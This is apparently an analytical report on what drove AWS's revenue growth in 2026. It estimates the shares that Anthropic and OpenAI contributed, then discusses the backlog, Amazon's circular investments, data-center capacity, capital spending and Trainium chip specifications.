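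But $11 billion a year is the minimum average over ten years. Anthropic's actual spending in 2026 could be well above that, or below it if AWS is still building the capacity. The minimum looks low for the amount of computing on offer. Anthropic announced in April that the agreement secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity, so the minimum works out to about $22 billion per gigawatt. Two months earlier, OpenAI had committed about $100 billion to AWS for roughly two gigawatts, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all five gigawatts would cost Anthropic $250 billion. The comparison is crude because the two contracts cover different mixes of chips and services, but the minimum is probably less than half of what Anthropic would owe if it used all the available capacity.

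### What Anthropic paid AWS

The best figure for Anthropic's 2025 spending on AWS is a leaked one, $2.66 billion from January to September, reported in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter, is a persistent critic of the AI industry and relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the bills. The monthly bill rose 174% between January and September, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. If it grew steadily between those months, Anthropic would have paid AWS about $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter against which AWS's 39% growth is measured.

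The prospectus gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs as one total for all its suppliers. These costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). In the second quarter, they were 48% of revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The total for 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' account of a draft (cited in Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

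| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | Computing and infrastructure, all suppliers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | about 2.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | about 2.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 |

The split of the $5.0 billion in costs between the last two quarters of 2025 is a guess. If costs rose every quarter, the third-quarter figure was between $1.6 billion and $2.5 billion.

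The leaked bills fit these totals. AWS would have received about 62% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and about 55% in the third quarter. If it received 55% in the fourth quarter too, Anthropic paid AWS about $4.2 billion in 2025.

AWS's part of the 2026 costs is harder to estimate. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went to computing that Anthropic rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays on multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). AWS probably supplied little of this. That same week, Jassy contrasted AWS with companies that rent out short-term capacity, and Anthropic had cancellable agreements with Elon Musk's xAI for computing on Nvidia chips. Google was also a large supplier, under a multi-year contract.

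| Assumption about the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's computing from AWS ($ billion) | Increase from a year earlier ($ billion) | Share of AWS's $13.0 billion increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the short-term computing, 40% of the rest | 1.9 | 0.7 | 6% |
| None of the short-term computing, 60% of the rest | 2.9 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 40% of the total | 3.9 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 55% of the total, as a year earlier | 5.4 | 4.2 | 32% |

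AWS also takes a commission when it sells Claude to other companies, and Anthropic may record that commission as a selling cost rather than a computing cost. A plausible commission would add a few hundred million dollars, perhaps $0.8 billion. Anthropic therefore accounted for between $1 billion and $5 billion of AWS's increase, or 8% to 38%. The most likely range is $2 billion to $3.5 billion, or about a seventh to a little over a quarter.

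Three of the four estimates in the table exceed the contract's quarterly average of $2.75 billion. AWS needed to receive only 28% of Anthropic's computing spending to reach that average.

Anthropic's computing costs across all suppliers rose by about $2.2 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, while AWS added $4.6 billion. Even if AWS had received every additional dollar, Anthropic's computing would explain less than half of AWS's increase, whether or not the leak is accurate. At a 55% share, it would explain about a quarter. Other customers must also have bought a great deal, although the timing of Anthropic's new contract, which began in May, fits the increase.

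Where's Your Ed At put Anthropic at 80% of Amazon's AI revenue when the annual run rate was $15 billion. That share would be $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on computing from all suppliers. Commissions could account for a little of the $3.0 billion, but AWS would still have needed to be nearly Anthropic's only supplier. If AWS received 55% of Anthropic's computing spending, that would be about $1.9 billion, half of AWS's AI revenue.

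### How the two companies record a Claude sale

Many companies buy Claude through AWS rather than directly from Anthropic, which counted more than 100,000 customers running it on Bedrock by April. AWS bills these customers, but Anthropic is legally the seller. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, a study for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic records the full price as revenue, and AWS receives a fee for the computing and a share of the sale.

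Suppose an insurer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock, and AWS charges Anthropic $30 for computing and a $15 commission. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $45 of costs, while AWS records $45 of revenue. The two companies' revenues would add up to $145, although the insurer paid only $100. For an open model that AWS can run without paying a developer, AWS could record the whole price as revenue.

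Amazon's multiples for Bedrock are therefore even harder to convert into AWS revenue. Amazon described growth in customer spending, which probably means amounts like the insurer's $100. If so, even a dollar figure for that spending would overstate Bedrock's contribution to AWS's growth.

Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Those sales totaled $7.8 billion across Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

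This total makes one influential estimate of Bedrock look too high. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Bedrock's run rate at $5.5 billion in the first quarter, with 80% to 90% or more of its customers using Anthropic's models. For the second quarter, they expected Bedrock to supply 53% of AWS's AI revenue and add nine percentage points to AWS's growth. Amazon later reported an annual AI run rate of more than $25 billion for that quarter, so 53% of the quarter's AI revenue would be about $3.3 billion. The study doesn't give Claude's share of Bedrock revenue, but if it was at least 80%, like its share of customers, AWS earned roughly $2.7 billion or more from Claude that quarter.

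But customers of all three marketplaces spent only about $5.5 billion on Claude that quarter, if the 48% share applied then. If two-thirds of those sales went through Bedrock, AWS would have had to keep more than 70 cents of each dollar to earn that much. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's own estimate that Anthropic keeps around 60 cents after paying for the computing used to answer customers' requests, and only slightly less on Bedrock. If AWS kept 45 cents, it would have earned about $1.7 billion from Claude on Bedrock. The SemiAnalysis figures may be closer to what customers spent than to what AWS recorded.

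How the money is divided could still explain some of AWS's high profits. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate an operating margin of about 55% for Bedrock, because AWS earns the commission without buying more machines. Jassy's comments suggested that AI as a whole earned less than core services. Both could be right if Bedrock is very profitable and renting large clusters to AI developers is much less so.

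It is also unclear who should count as the customer. When the insurer uses Claude on Bedrock, AWS's fee is a cost to Anthropic, so the estimates above count it as part of Anthropic's contribution, even though the demand came from the insurer. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's top five customers made up about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 250 customers were paying it more than $10 million a year. In relying on Anthropic, AWS is therefore partly relying on thousands of companies that might have bought a different model from AWS if Claude had not existed.

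### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI contributed little or nothing to AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft Azure was still recording all of OpenAI's cloud spending in June 2025. Anything OpenAI paid AWS in the third quarter of 2026 therefore counted almost entirely as growth.

AWS and OpenAI announced their first large contract, worth $38 billion over seven years, in November 2025. OpenAI was to start using AWS's Nvidia-based servers immediately and have all the planned capacity by the end of 2026. In February 2026 OpenAI made its Trainium commitment, which GeekWire's *Amazon Invests Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic* put at $100 billion. By late May, OpenAI's models were also on sale through Bedrock under the same kind of arrangement as Claude.

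| Agreement | Signed or announced | Size | Revenue by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nvidia-based servers | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Yes, up to about $1.4 billion a quarter |
| OpenAI, Trainium capacity | February 2026 | About $100 billion, two gigawatts | Probably little |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | By May 2026 | Depends on sales | Some, from a standing start |
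| Anthropic | April 2026 | At least $110 billion over ten years | Yes, from May |
| Meta, Graviton processors | April 2026 | Tens of millions of cores | Unclear |

The first contract averages $1.4 billion a quarter, but OpenAI would spend that much only once AWS had delivered most of the servers. A reasonable guess for the third quarter is half that, or $0.7 billion. The Trainium contract probably added little by then. AWS was still working toward nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity for Anthropic by the end of 2026, so it is unlikely to have had much of OpenAI's two gigawatts running by September. If much of it was running, OpenAI's contribution would be larger than the table suggests.

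Jassy described Meta's agreement in processor cores rather than dollars. Hypothetically, 20 million cores at one cent per core per hour would cost Meta about $1.75 billion a year, or $440 million a quarter. If Meta had used all of them throughout the third quarter, that would be around 3% of AWS's $13.0 billion increase. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also have large Graviton agreements, so some of the growth in ordinary processors came from AI developers too.

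On these estimates, AWS's two largest AI customers most likely added about $2.75 billion (Anthropic) and $0.7 billion (OpenAI) to its quarterly revenue. Revenue from all other customers would then have risen from $31.8 billion to about $41.4 billion, or 30%. In a more extreme case, Anthropic added $5 billion and OpenAI $1.4 billion, and revenue from other customers rose about 21%. AWS as a whole grew 20% in the third quarter of 2025, so growth from other customers probably sped up considerably, though in the more extreme case most of the acceleration would have come from Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two had gone elsewhere, customers waiting for capacity would probably have replaced some of their spending.

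### From $200 billion to $578 billion

AWS's backlog grew from about $200 billion at the end of September 2025 to $244 billion at the end of December and $578 billion at the end of September 2026. It almost tripled over the year, while third-quarter revenue grew 39%.

Long contracts explain much of the difference. Anthropic's minimum commitment added $110 billion to the total AWS customers had signed for, but it brings in an average of only $2.75 billion a quarter. A one-year contract worth $11 billion would bring in the same amount each quarter while adding a tenth as much to the total.

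The contracts in the backlog at the end of 2025 had an average of 4.1 years left. If customers used equal amounts each year, AWS would record about $60 billion of revenue from them a year, or $15 billion a quarter. That was about 40% of AWS's quarterly revenue in early 2026. The rest came from shorter contracts, pay-as-you-go customers, and spending above contract minimums. Since then, the contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI have probably lengthened the average, so dividing the present backlog of $578 billion by 4.1 would overstate the revenue it brings in each year.

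The backlog rose by $378 billion even as AWS delivered services from it, so new contracts must have totaled more than that. If AWS recorded about $60 billion in revenue from contracts over the year, customers signed roughly $440 billion of new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI committed $248 billion, more than half of the new business, if OpenAI's $100 billion came on top of its earlier $38 billion.

Jassy called the backlog diversified. Anthropic and OpenAI make up at most about 43% of it, or 36% if OpenAI's larger commitment included the earlier one. The true shares are slightly lower because AWS has already delivered some of the services. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis* cited a report by The Information that the two companies accounted for about half of the big cloud companies' combined backlog, or $748 billion.

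At least $330 billion of AWS's backlog therefore comes from customers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier the whole backlog was $200 billion, including anything Anthropic had already promised, so other customers' commitments rose by at least 65%. That supports Jassy's description, though these customers include Meta and perhaps other AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, both young companies, still account for around two-fifths of the backlog, so it is diversified only by the standards of this industry.

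Current revenue is much less concentrated. Anthropic's spending on computing, $1.9 billion to $5.4 billion in the third quarter, was about 4% to 12% of AWS's revenue before commissions. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies 10% or more of its total revenue. For Amazon that threshold is about $20 billion a quarter, so Amazon could depend on Anthropic for a large part of AWS's growth without having to report it.

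The value of the backlog depends on whether these customers can pay. Anthropic owes its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean, so its payments for the next year look safe. Its ability to pay in later years depends much more on its growth. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half, and many of its customers could leave long before its contracts with suppliers end.

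### Circular financing

Amazon invests in Anthropic and OpenAI, and both pay AWS for computing. Critics argue that AWS is partly selling to itself, and that its growth would vanish if the investments stopped.

The sums are large enough to take this seriously. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and had agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, according to EconoTimes. Amazon invested $10 billion of the $18 billion between April and June, when Anthropic's entire computing costs were $5.6 billion. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that the investment and the $110 billion contract were parts of one deal. Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI in February, with up to $35 billion to follow, according to Zitron's *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*.

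Amazon has probably put more cash into Anthropic than AWS has received from it for computing. AWS received roughly $11 billion to $16 billion from Anthropic between January 2024 and September 2026, if its share of Anthropic's computing costs was about 60% in 2024 and matched the estimates above after that.

Anthropic needed investors' money to pay for its computing in 2025. Its revenue from January to September was $2.55 billion, less than its reported AWS bill alone. Amazon's investment may not have paid that bill directly.

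By 2026 Anthropic's sales were enough to pay AWS, even in the third quarter, when it had an operating loss. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, while computing costs were $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, though Franzen notes that the company credited this partly to the timing of payments. Short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for charitable donations pushed it to the third-quarter loss of $567 million.

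Anthropic also had plenty of money besides Amazon's. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion. Without Amazon's $18 billion, it would have had around $113 billion left. Anthropic's customers could cover its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 but not a year earlier, so the revenue AWS added over that year depended less on investors than the revenue it already had.

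Some of Anthropic's customers may also rely on investors' money. One of its largest customers in 2025 was Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. Dina reported that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year. If investors stopped funding such companies, Anthropic would lose sales and might buy less from AWS beyond its minimum.

The objection is stronger for OpenAI. Amazon's first $15 billion is several times what AWS can plausibly have earned from OpenAI by September 2026, and Anthropic's accounts are no evidence that OpenAI can pay. But OpenAI probably accounted for 10% or less of AWS's increase, so the objection matters more for the backlog than for the 39% growth. Amazon has offered to invest a total of $83 billion in the two companies, about a third of the $248 billion they have committed to spend at AWS. Even if they spent all of Amazon's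 money at AWS, they would have to find the other two-thirds elsewhere.

Amazon's investments are not simply discounts, because it gets shares in return. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's Anthropic stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, based on a February valuation. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon was carrying the stake at $238.7 billion by the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend at AWS. Amazon records these gains outside AWS, so they did not inflate AWS's $45.98 billion of revenue.

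Amazon's investment could still have influenced where that revenue went. A developer that needs several gigawatts of computing capacity has few suppliers to choose from, and Amazon's offer of up to $25 billion in new investment gave Anthropic a reason to commit to AWS. If the offer influenced Anthropic's choice, it won AWS business that another cloud company might have had, even though Anthropic could afford the computing without Amazon's money.

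## Sites, power and spending: the new data-center capacity

AWS can't bill Anthropic or OpenAI for machines it hasn't installed, however much they have promised to spend. If customers take new machines almost as soon as AWS switches them on, the pace of installation sets the pace of revenue. This is the supply argument, and it rests on one equation:

revenue = capacity × share of capacity sold × price per unit of capacity

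A cloud company with many unsold machines can grow by finding customers for them. Once it has sold nearly everything, it has to add capacity or raise prices to keep growing. If AWS had 10 gigawatts of capacity, had sold 95% of it and charged $12 billion a year per gigawatt, its annual revenue would be $114 billion. Selling the last 5% would add $6 billion a year, while adding four more gigawatts, also 95% sold, would add about $46 billion.

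There is little sign of unsold capacity, falling prices or customers taking less than AWS had planned for, any of which would count against this explanation. The day before the October results, *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Jassy had said customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. The backlog also grew over the summer, from the $496 billion that Millward reported in July to $578 billion.

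According to the translation of the October call that 鲍 published, AWS was charging more for short-term use of the previous generation of Trainium chips than it had in the first half of the year. Old chips normally get cheaper when new ones arrive, so the increase suggests a shortage.

A 20% price increase on short-term rentals of one family of older chips is very unlikely to have caused the latest rise in AWS's growth rate, even though that rise took only about $0.8 billion in extra revenue. The increase would have to apply to $4 billion of quarterly sales to bring in that much, and $4 billion is almost two-thirds of AWS's entire AI revenue in the second quarter.

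All of this evidence comes from Amazon, which has an interest in looking sold out. Claims of a shortage are also routine in the industry. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* pointed out in 2025 that all the big cloud companies had repeatedly said demand was outpacing supply. Customers could also have reserved more computing than they need, leaving some of the sold capacity idle, and AWS's sales would not suffer until their contracts ended.

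### Gigawatts added

Amazon has described AWS's capacity in several ways since the autumn of 2025.

| Date | What Amazon disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 3.8 gigawatts added in 12 months, and at least one more expected by the end of December |
| October 2025 | Twice as much capacity as in 2022, and on track to double again by 2027 |
| Spring 2026 | 3.9 gigawatts added in 2025, with total capacity to double by the end of 2027 |
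| July 2026 | Too little capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably in 2027 |
| October 2026 | One AI accelerator installed about every 14 seconds |

The October 2025 statements in Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) imply that AWS had at least 7.6 gigawatts of capacity. If capacity had doubled since 2022, half of it was new, and that half included at least 3.8 gigawatts added in the latest year. If AWS had also added two gigawatts between 2022 and the autumn of 2024, which is a guess, its total was 11.6 gigawatts.

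If that guess is right, capacity grew 49% in the year to September 2025, from 7.8 gigawatts to 11.6, while revenue grew 20%. Revenue growth reached 39% a year later. This fits the supply argument if new capacity takes several quarters to produce its full revenue.

The new capacity could also plausibly account for the size of the revenue increase. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $13.0 billion in the year to September 2026, or $52 billion at an annual rate. If all of that came from the 3.8 gigawatts added in the year before, each gigawatt brought in $13.7 billion a year. In the autumn of 2025, AWS as a whole brought in about $11.4 billion a year per gigawatt, based on the same guess about its size.

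The timing of the acceleration is harder to explain with new capacity. AWS added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to September 2025 and 3.9 in calendar 2025, so it added only slightly more in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. Capacity grew by roughly one gigawatt a quarter throughout, yet the revenue AWS added each quarter rose from $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

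A steady supply of gigawatts can't produce that rise on its own. AWS may have installed machines faster in 2026, or earned more from each gigawatt as it filled its sites with accelerators. It may also have counted some sites in 2025 that had no chips until 2026. Jassy said in October 2025 that his capacity count covered power, data centers and chips, which makes the last possibility less likely. But in the shareholder letter, Amazon called its 3.9 gigawatts "power capacity", which could include sites without servers.

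Doubling capacity in the two years to the end of 2027 would mean growth of 41% a year, or 36% if AWS measures the doubling from October 2025. Both rates are close to AWS's current revenue growth, so AWS could keep growing about this fast by completing its planned sites and charging the same prices.

### From land to revenue: Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built for Anthropic across several US data centers, including a large campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. In April 2024, Amazon announced that it would invest $11 billion in the Indiana campus. By the end of October 2025, about 18 months later, Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 chips, and Anthropic was using it to build and run Claude.

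A site like this starts with land and a grid connection. The utility must check whether its lines can carry the load and may have to build a substation. Builders then put up the data halls and install cooling, backup generators and electrical equipment. AWS installs the chips last because they are expensive and would lose value quickly while sitting idle without power. Engineers wire them together and test them before the customer can start work.

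Amazon pays for these components 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, according to the shareholder letter. A site that started earning in July 2026 might have followed this schedule:

| Stage | Time before first bill | Date of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | 24 months | July 2024 |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | 12 to 18 months | January to July 2025 |
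| Chips, servers and networking | 6 months | January 2026 |

Amazon gave the limits of 6 and 24 months, but the order and the middle row are assumptions. Amazon makes its spending decisions even earlier. Millward reported that Jassy said in October that the company had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters. If it planned as far ahead in the past, it roughly decided its third-quarter 2026 capacity in 2024, when some of the demand that later filled it, such as companies' use of AI agents, was barely visible.

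Rainier's 500,000 chips need about half a gigawatt, assuming one kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. That is about an eighth of the power capacity AWS added in the year to September 2025. At an assumed $1 per chip per hour, the chips would bring in $1.1 billion a quarter. Most of this would count as year-over-year growth in the third quarter of 2026, because the cluster had only recently opened a year earlier.

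Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips, in Rainier and elsewhere, by the end of 2025. At the same price, those chips would bring in $2.2 billion a quarter, which is within the $1.9 billion to $5.4 billion that Anthropic's accounts suggest it spent on AWS computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Outsiders can check some of this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large AI data centers, uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much power a site can use. Cooling equipment is visible from above and has to match the heat the chips give off. Permits for backup generators provide another measure of a site's size. Neither method shows how many of the chips are working or what a customer pays for them. Images of one campus in Indiana can't confirm a company-wide total, because AWS's data centers are spread around the world.

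### An accelerator every 14 seconds

In October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 a day, or 570,000 in a 92-day quarter. At that rate, AWS would need 81 days to install as many chips as Rainier had in October 2025.

The power used and revenue earned depend on the kind of accelerator. Trainium chips generally use less electricity and cost less to rent than Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, and Jassy didn't give the mix of chips. The estimates below cover one quarter's installations and assume that every chip is rented all the time. The power estimates include the rest of the server and the cooling.

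| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator (kilowatts) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Power for 570,000 (gigawatts) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Price per accelerator per hour | $1.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Revenue per year ($ billion) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Revenue per quarter ($ billion) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

In the middle case, accelerators need about 0.7 gigawatts a quarter. AWS was adding about one gigawatt a quarter in 2025, which leaves some room for the ordinary servers that core services need. In the high case, accelerators alone would need more than AWS was adding in 2025.

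A chip installed halfway through a quarter earns half a quarter's revenue that quarter. If AWS installs chips at a constant rate, about half of each quarter's increase in revenue comes from chips installed that quarter. The other half comes from chips installed the quarter before, which now earn revenue for the full three months. The bottom row of the table is the sum of the two.

The middle case would therefore raise AWS's AI revenue by $1.9 billion a quarter. AI revenue would have grown by a similar amount, $2.0 billion a quarter, if its annual run rate rose from $25 billion to $33 billion over the summer. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because prices of $1 or $3 an hour would be about as easy to defend and would give very different results.

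The real contribution could be smaller for several reasons. Some accelerators replace older ones, so they add less revenue than calculated. Others may run Alexa or Amazon's shopping assistant, which bring AWS no revenue. Jassy's rate may also be the one AWS had reached by late October rather than the average for the third quarter.

The rate also doesn't show that AWS was installing chips faster than a year earlier. If the additional 500,000 chips that Anthropic was due to use by the end of 2025 had all been installed in November and December, AWS would have installed one about every 11 seconds. Anthropic was probably already using some of them outside Rainier, so the true rate was lower. Still, AWS may have installed chips almost as fast in late 2025 as in October 2026. In 鲍's translation, Jassy said the previous year's large capacity expansion was one reason the yearly comparison was difficult.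 Newer chips each do more work, so the same number of installations could still have produced more revenue.

### Capital spending, and how long it takes to pay

Amazon's capital spending more than doubled from $34.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $75.9 billion a year later, according to 金融界's *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026). Amazon's results support the 2026 figure, since subtracting the three earlier quarters from its net purchases for the year to September leaves about $76 billion.

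| Quarter | Amazon's cash capital spending ($ billion) | Revenue AWS added since previous quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 34.2 | 2.1 |
| Q4 2025 | about 38 | 2.6 |
| Q1 2026 | about 43 | 2.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 53.1 | 4.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 75.9 | 3.7 |

Most of the $75.9 billion can't have contributed to third-quarter revenue. Spending takes 6 to 24 months to produce revenue, so that quarter's revenue depended on spending between the summer of 2024 and early 2026. Amazon expected much of what it spends on AWS in 2026 to earn money in 2027 and 2028.

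Comparing AWS's revenue growth with Amazon's spending a year earlier gives a rough estimate of the return. Amazon's net purchases in the year to September 2025 were $115.9 billion, and AWS's annualized revenue rose by $52 billion over the next year, or about 45 cents for each dollar spent. If a quarter of the spending went on warehouses, satellites and other things unrelated to AWS, the figure is 60 cents. Using spending in the year to September 2026 instead gives only 25 cents, but this understates the return because most of the new equipment has barely started to earn revenue.

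These ratios leave out electricity and staff costs, so they don't measure profit. They also include some growth that probably came from better use of older machines rather than from new equipment. But they make Jassy's claim that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years look reasonable. Buildings take longer to break even, and can last more than 30 years.

Spending is also an unreliable measure of how much capacity Amazon is buying. In February, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, but in July it raised that to $220 billion because memory and other components had become more expensive. The extra $20 billion, more than a fifth of the planned $92 billion increase over 2025, didn't buy any extra machines.

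Leases cause the opposite error, because Amazon can rent a finished building for 15 or 20 years and, under many such leases, the rent never appears in capital spending. At the end of 2025, Amazon had committed to pay $96.4 billion on leases that had not yet begun, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts. That total includes warehouses and offices, but some of it was probably for data centers opening in 2026 or later.

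The third quarter may also have been unusually expensive. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, so its plan leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. That is more than a third less than the $75.9 billion it spent in the third. Amazon may have bought chips or memory early while it could get them. If so, the jump in third-quarter spending overstates how much faster AWS is building.

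### Why capacity arrives unevenly, and what limits it

AWS can install chips at a steady rate and still have uneven revenue. A substation supplies no power until it is finished, and then it can supply several buildings. A developer training a large model may need most of a cluster before it can start. If AWS builds a 500,000-chip cluster at one chip every 14 seconds and the customer pays only from the day it takes over the cluster, AWS earns nothing from it for 81 days and then starts earning from all the chips at once.

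At $1.50 per chip per hour, such a cluster would bring in $18 million a day. If AWS handed it over 45 days late, it would lose about $0.8 billion of revenue that quarter, as much as the revenue behind the entire rise in the yearly growth rate between the second and third quarters. The slower quarterly growth over the summer could therefore be due to the timing of one or two deliveries.

Power is the hardest limit to overcome quickly. AWS may be able to get chips sooner by paying more, but a utility can't build a transmission line in a few weeks at any price. A site with a working grid connection is therefore valuable even before it has a building.

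Memory chips became a second limit in 2026. Every server needs them, so a shortage affects core services as well as AI. When Amazon's Dave Fildes listed the usual risks to its forecasts in October 2025, he mentioned neither memory supply nor energy prices. A year later, according to 鲍's translation, he listed both. Amazon's higher spending suggests it got much of the memory it needed by paying more, though some machines may still have arrived late.

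Local opposition affects capacity more slowly. People who live near a proposed data center often object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and a county can refuse permission. This mostly happens before construction, so losing a site in 2026 would reduce AWS's capacity in 2027 or 2028. Third-quarter revenue depended on sites approved long before.

Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity in 2027 too, and called the demand AWS already had for 2028 "striking". When customers are waiting, easing any of these limits would raise revenue even without new customers. The supply argument therefore better explains when revenue arrived than why customers wanted so much computing.

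### Owned and rented capacity

A cloud company that is short of capacity can rent some from a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. This is faster than building because the neocloud already has the site and the chips. But according to Millward, Jassy told investors in October that renting from a neocloud gave a cloud provider an operating margin "about 3,500 basis points worse" (35 percentage points) than a data center on a long lease.

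If a customer pays AWS $100 for computing, AWS keeps about $39 when it runs the machines in a building on a long lease and makes its average margin of about 39%. If it rents the same capacity from a neocloud, it keeps $4 by Jassy's estimate, and the $35 difference goes to the neocloud and its lenders.

A gap of that kind is easy to explain, because a neocloud has to make its own profit, usually pays more to borrow than Amazon does, and can charge more when capacity is scarce. An owner also benefits for longer. Jassy expects each data center to house five or six generations of servers, while a company that rents for five years gets only one. But he gave no calculation for the 35 points, and he was comparing AWS favorably with rivals that rely more on rented capacity. The real gap must vary with the length of the contract and chip prices at signing.

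Jassy said that "most" of AWS's capacity was owned or on long leases, so some could have been rented short-term. AWS's profits make it unlikely that such rentals accounted for much of the growth. If a third of the $13.0 billion increase had come from capacity rented from neoclouds, at margins 35 points lower, AWS's operating income would have been about $1.5 billion lower and its margin more than three percentage points lower. Its margin instead rose by four points over the year, although other savings could have offset part of such a cost.

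## Chip specifications and shipments: Trainium and Graviton

Jassy credits AWS's cost advantage to its chips as well as its buildings. In October he told investors that running on Amazon's own chip gives customers more for their money and costs AWS less, Millward reported. But if AWS would have sold the same computing anyway, a cheaper chip raises profit without raising revenue. The chips help explain the 39% growth only if they let AWS sell more computing than it otherwise could have.

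### How Trainium does its arithmetic

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications, but the tables hold only two million numbers, so the chip uses each number a thousand times. Fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than multiplying it, so a good AI chip fetches each one as rarely as possible.

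Trainium does this with a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbors instead of returning them to memory after each step. AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* describes the cores inside Trainium2, where a calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Software copies a block of numbers, called a tile, from the chip's main memory into a small, fast memory on the core. In Trainium2 this holds 28 megabytes.
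2. The tensor engine, which contains the grid, multiplies the tiles.
3. The totals collect in a second small memory of 2 megabytes.
4. Two other engines do the simpler steps, such as adding up a row, and a fourth runs programmers' own code for anything unusual.

An Nvidia GPU also has hardware for multiplying tables of numbers, but its design began with graphics. It runs thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) and switches between them while some wait for memory. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia has added AI hardware to that design in each generation since 2017. On Trainium, software plans more of the data movement in advance, which keeps the chip simpler but makes it harder to program.

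### From Trainium2 to Trainium4

The figures for Trainium2 and Trainium3 come from AWS's technical documents, except for the sizes of the linked groups and the figures for Trainium2's links. The Trainium2 link figures come from Tom's Hardware. Amazon expects Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. The Trainium4 column multiplies Trainium3's figures by the multiples Amazon has announced.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (target) |
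|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 667 | 671 | not given |
| Same, 8-bit numbers | 1,299 | 2,517 | about 7,600 |
| Same, 4-bit numbers | not given | 2,517 | about 25,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 2.9 | 4.9 | about 25 |
| Links to other chips (terabytes per second) | 1.28 | 2.56 | about 5.1 |
| Most chips in one linked group | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

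Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less work to multiply. Trainium3 nearly doubled the speed for 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit speed almost unchanged, so a developer who trains in 16 bits gains little arithmetic speed from the newer chip.

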